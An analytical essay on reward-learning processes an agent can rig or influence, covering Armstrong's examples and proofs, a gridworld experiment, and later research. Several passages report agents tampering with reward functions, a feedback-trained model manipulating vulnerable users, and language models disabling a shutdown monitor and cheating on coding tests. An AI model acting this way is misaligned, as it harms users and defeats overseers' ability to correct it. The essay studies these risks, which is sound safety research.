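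In 2021 Armstrong argued that processes which are unriggable but influenceable are rare and unstable. The child's process is unriggable only while it thinks the two kinds of disagreement between its parents are equally likely, and almost any extra information will make one seem more likely than the other. Suppose the child could read its father's diary before asking anyone. If the diary showed he would say "banker", the child would ask him and get 10. If it showed he would say "doctor", the child would ask its mother instead and expect 5.5. So before opening the diary the child would expect 7.75, compared with 5.5 if it had no diary to read. Strictly, a process that allows for the diary was riggable all along, because the definition applies to every history the agent might reach.

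Armstrong contrasted this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and answers for them. A child that asks only one question can't tell this from the original set-up, because each answer is still equally likely from each parent. But reading the ghost's diary changes what the child expects to hear from both parents in the same way, so the child still can't influence the answer by choosing whom to ask. The process stays uninfluenceable even when the child learns more.

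This is a good reason not to rely on an unriggable process in an agent that can investigate its surroundings. It does less to remove the worry about chess, because if nothing the agent can observe helps it predict a fair coin, the process stays unriggable and the agent goes on swapping. If it could predict the coin, it could choose its reward function outright.

### The stronger condition from 2015

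The chess swap satisfies the weaker of Armstrong's two conditions from 2015, since the expected probability of each reward function does not change. It fails the stronger one, which requires this to hold given any fact. Given that the coin lands heads, the white reward function is certainly correct if the agent leaves the reward functions alone and certainly incorrect if it swaps them. The child's process also fails the stronger condition when the four pairs of answers are equally likely, because given that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of parent decides which reward function is correct. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it suggests that the stronger condition is closer to uninfluenceability and the weaker one to unriggability.

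The comparison assumes that how the coin falls is independent of the agent's act. An earlier version of the stronger condition, in *Value learning: ultra-sophisticated Cake or Death* (2014), made that restriction explicit by covering only events independent of the actions being compared. Armstrong felt that this was sufficient, but didn't trust the feeling because he had felt the same about the weaker condition.

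The restricted condition covers an ordinary coin, but not the coin in environments A and B, because that coin depends on the agent's act. The independent fact there is which of the two environments the agent is in, and given that fact, swapping makes no difference to the reward function. The restricted condition would therefore allow the swap, as uninfluenceability does. The 2015 wording, read literally, would still forbid it, because it covers any fact, including facts that the agent's own act brings about.

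## What rigging costs, the counterfactual repair and its limits

The child who knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" picks its own career by picking whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues show that it may even accept a loss to do so. They add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, which applies whichever career the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 that way and only 1 if it asks its father. But asking the father is better by both reward functions, scoring 10 against 9 by the banker function and 1 against 0 by the doctor function. The child accepts a guaranteed loss under both functions to determine which one applies, and it would do the same for any penalty below 9.

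### Sacrificing reward with certainty

Armstrong and colleagues define this behaviour for any two policies that continue from the same history. The first policy sacrifices reward with certainty to the second if, under every reward function the learning process might select, every possible outcome of the second scores higher than every possible outcome of the first.

Their Proposition 6 states that if a learning process is unriggable, then a policy that maximises its value never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy. (The value is the expected reward, scored by whichever reward function the agent ends up with.) This is meant as a point in favour of unriggable processes, but it is not true in general. Here is a counterexample, which is not in the paper. The agent goes left or right, a fair coin lands, and the two together determine which of four reward functions it learns:

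| Outcome | Function learnt | Score by R1 | Score by R2 | Score by R3 | Score by R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, heads | R1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Left, tails | R2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Right, heads | R3 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| Right, tails | R4 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 6 |

The average of R1 and R2 is the same function as the average of R3 and R4, so the process is unriggable. Going left earns 10 whichever way the coin lands, and going right earns 6, so the agent goes left. Yet both outcomes on the right score higher than both outcomes on the left under each of the four functions.

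The proof gives each reward function a threshold that separates the two policies' scores, then wrongly assumes that the threshold for a mixture of functions is the same mixture of their thresholds. Here R1 and R2 need thresholds between 10 and 11, while R3 and R4 need thresholds between 5 and 6, even though R1 and R2 average to the same function as R3 and R4. This can't happen with only two candidate functions, so the proposition holds for the career and chess examples. It also holds for every uninfluenceable process, because the agent's policy has no effect on which function is correct, so a policy that does better by all of them must have the higher value.

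A learning process is riggable if and only if some affine relabelling makes the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty (Theorem 7). Relabelling keeps the learning rule but replaces the reward functions it selects, and it is affine if a mixture of two functions becomes the same mixture of their replacements.

In the career example without the penalty, the proof's relabelling turns the banker function into one that gives a reward of 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father. It turns the doctor function into one that gives −1 for asking the mother and 0 for asking the father. The child gets 1 if it asks its mother, which selects the new banker function, and 0 if it asks its father, which selects the new doctor function. So it asks its mother, though both new functions give 1 more for asking the father.

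The theorem shows that a riggable rule does not by itself prevent the agent from sacrificing reward. Whether the agent does so depends on which reward functions the designer chooses. With the original rewards and no penalty, for example, the child rigs its career and sacrifices nothing, since neither reward function depends on which parent it asks.

The proof here also contains a slip. The paper defines a relabelling as injective, meaning that it must send different reward functions to different reward functions. But the proof sends every reward function the process might select onto a single line, where one number fixes each function. This works for two candidates, which already lie on a line. If there are three candidates that don't all lie on one line, the map flattens a plane onto a line, so it must send some different functions to the same point.

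The damage is easily repaired by adding a small multiple of the original function to each relabelled one. Any small enough multiple makes the map injective, and since the proof leaves a gap of 1 between the better and the worse choice, a small change doesn't alter which choice the agent makes or which is better. So every riggable process is one relabelling away from a certain loss. The other half of the theorem, that only riggable processes are one relabelling away from a certain loss, relies on Proposition 6 and fails with it, because the process in the table is unriggable and leads to a certain loss without any relabelling.

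### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues also offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they introduce with an example about an envelope. Suppose an agent must maximise the reward function that somebody wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago. It can't change what they wrote, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the agent must instead maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the contents itself. The repair is to have it maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

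The general construction needs the original learning process and a default policy, which the designer chooses. For each environment μ, the probability that R is the correct reward function is

P(R | μ) = Σ over complete histories h of P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

The counterfactual repair assigns each environment the reward function that the original rule would select if the agent followed the default policy there. The result depends on the environment, not on what the agent actually does, so the agent learns about its reward function by learning which environment it is in. If the default is to ask the mother, the correct career is the one she would name. The agent may still ask the father, but his answer is only evidence of what she would say. *Learning and manipulating learning* applies the repair to the two guards by having the agent follow what the truthful guard would have said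 if asked immediately.

The paper's appendix gives a second, algebraic repair. After each action, it adds a correction to the reward function that cancels the action's effect on the expected reward function. Suppose one action guarantees reward function R, while another lets a fair coin decide between R and R′. If the default is the first action, an agent that takes the second ends up with either 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ or an equal mixture of R and R′. These two outcomes average to R, but the first penalizes success by R′. The counterfactual repair with the same default gives the agent R in either case. The algebraic repair also guarantees only that the process is unriggable, which the chess example showed is not enough.

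### The gridworld experiment

To compare the two kinds of agent, Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a grid four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south. The banker function assigns 10 to the money, the doctor function assigns 1 to the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every step. The first parent the agent visits settles its career. If it visits neither, it stays evenly divided. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall, or has taken ten steps.

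The standard agent uses this learning rule unchanged. The counterfactual agent uses the repaired version, with a default policy of walking east three times, so its correct reward function is whatever the mother would say. Both agents learnt by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will lead to in each situation. Armstrong and colleagues ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up. They scored the standard agent twice, once by the reward function it had adopted and once by the mother's answer, which they treated as true.

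| What the agent believes about its parents | What the standard agent does | Nominal score | True score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
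| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case the standard agent asks its mother a pointless question. It already knows her answer, but the rule makes it a banker only after she gives it, so the agent takes four extra steps to ask. Those steps reduce its reward by 0.4 under both reward functions, so this is another certain sacrifice. In the second case it avoids the question, like the agent in Cake or Death that foresees the answer "cake". It walks straight to the money, which it values at half of 10, and collects nothing its parents would have wanted.

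In the third case, the unriggable one, the father is nearer, so the standard agent saves two steps by asking him. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and then the agent fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3. In the fourth case, the uninfluenceable one, the father's answer reveals what the mother would have said, so both agents ask him.

These results illustrate the definitions, but they can't validate the standard used to score them. The mother's answer counts as true only because the designers chose a default policy that walks to her. Had the default been to visit the father, the standard agent in the third case would have scored a perfect 5.2. In the first case, the correct career would have been medicine, and the standard agent's true score would have fallen from 9.5 to −0.5. The 1,000 runs show that Q-learning finds the policies one can work out by hand from the rewards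 and distances, but they add no evidence about which parent the agent should obey.

### What an uninfluenceable process leaves open

The most awkward limit, which Armstrong and colleagues concede, is that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. But being able to make such corrections was much of the reason for having the agent learn its values. An uninfluenceable process also requires the designers to settle a great deal rigorously beforehand, including what the words in the rule mean. For example, an agent that is to learn by asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave this problem aside and suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

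*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Everitt and his co-authors draw a causal diagram and look for a path that runs from the agent's action, through its reward function, to its reward. The agent can have a reason to change the reward function as a means to more reward only if such a path exists, and even then it may not have one. In their example, an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Visiting the user would correct the function, while visiting certain squares lets the agent alter it directly. A standard agent alters it so that rocks and diamonds both count, then collects both.

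Their analysis covers counterfactual learning as well as agents that treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed intended reward function. Under their assumptions, either kind of agent would influence the feedback only to make it more informative. This removes the motive to rig, but the agent still has a motive to gather information, and they give the unpleasant example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. They also note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy. This could be a serious problem in the envelope example, because people who never turned the agent on would never have seen its mistakes and so would have written nothing in response to them.

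To deal with this, they propose an agent that learns by an uninfluenceable process but plans as if that process will never change, much as an indifferent agent plans as if its values will never change. The agent then has no reason to prevent the user from replacing the process, and if the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with one that outputs the reward function currently installed. This is the best answer available to the concession about run-time correction. But it brings back some of the problems with indifference, since an agent that plans this way has no reason to keep the replacement mechanism working.

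Koen Holtman, who has published designs for safe agents, objected to uninfluenceability in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. Holtman's example was a learning process that always gives probability 1 to a reward function measuring how much the human teacher smiles. The process is uninfluenceable because nothing the agent does can change that probability, but the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Holtman concluded that the mathematical property doesn't have the effect its name implies, and that this line of work was probably a dead end unless someone added further constraints. Holtman suggested modeling the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment, then removing the agent's incentive to influence that state of mind.

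The example is correct, but it refutes a claim that Armstrong and colleagues had already said they were not making. They ask whether a learning process is bad, not whether the agent's reward function or behaviour is flawed. Rewarding an agent for smiles is a bad choice, and it would be equally bad if a programmer had written that reward by hand with no learning involved. Everitt and his co-authors likewise distinguish tampering with a reward function from exploiting a badly specified one. Still, Holtman identifies a mistake that readers could easily make. An uninfluenceable process protects the teacher's answers from an agent seeking an easier goal, but it does not protect the teacher from an agent whose correctly learnt goal is best served by manipulating people.

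### Later work on rewards that an agent can influence

The envelope assumes that what people would have wanted without the agent is a good guide to what it should do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine that assumption for people whose own preferences change. They compare eight objectives, one of which scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing. This objective is close to counterfactual learning, but it can still reward harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. If left alone, he would keep longing for it, so the objective favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there. Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either risk this kind of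 influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Their evidence is theory and small constructed examples, and it concerns changes in a person's preferences, whereas Armstrong's problem concerns changes in the reward function the agent adopts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the same framework and treats influence on preferences as neither bad nor avoidable.

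The experiments with language models are about related problems. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on approval from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, as few as 2% of the users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learnt to identify those users and encourage them, while behaving properly with the rest. This is evidence that training can produce models that manipulate the people who supply the feedback. But the model was not uncertain about its reward function and had no future values to steer. Its reward was approval, so the case is more like Holtman's smiles than like Cake or Death.

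*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) comes closer to indifference. Its method lets an agent refuse changes to its goal without penalty, scores each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. An agent with such a goal has nothing to gain by preventing a change. Hudson tried a version of this in the instructions to three language models. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they were told only to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time on average. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, but cheated about as often as before. The experiment measured whether the models resisted correction, but gave them no opportunity to influence what the correction would be.
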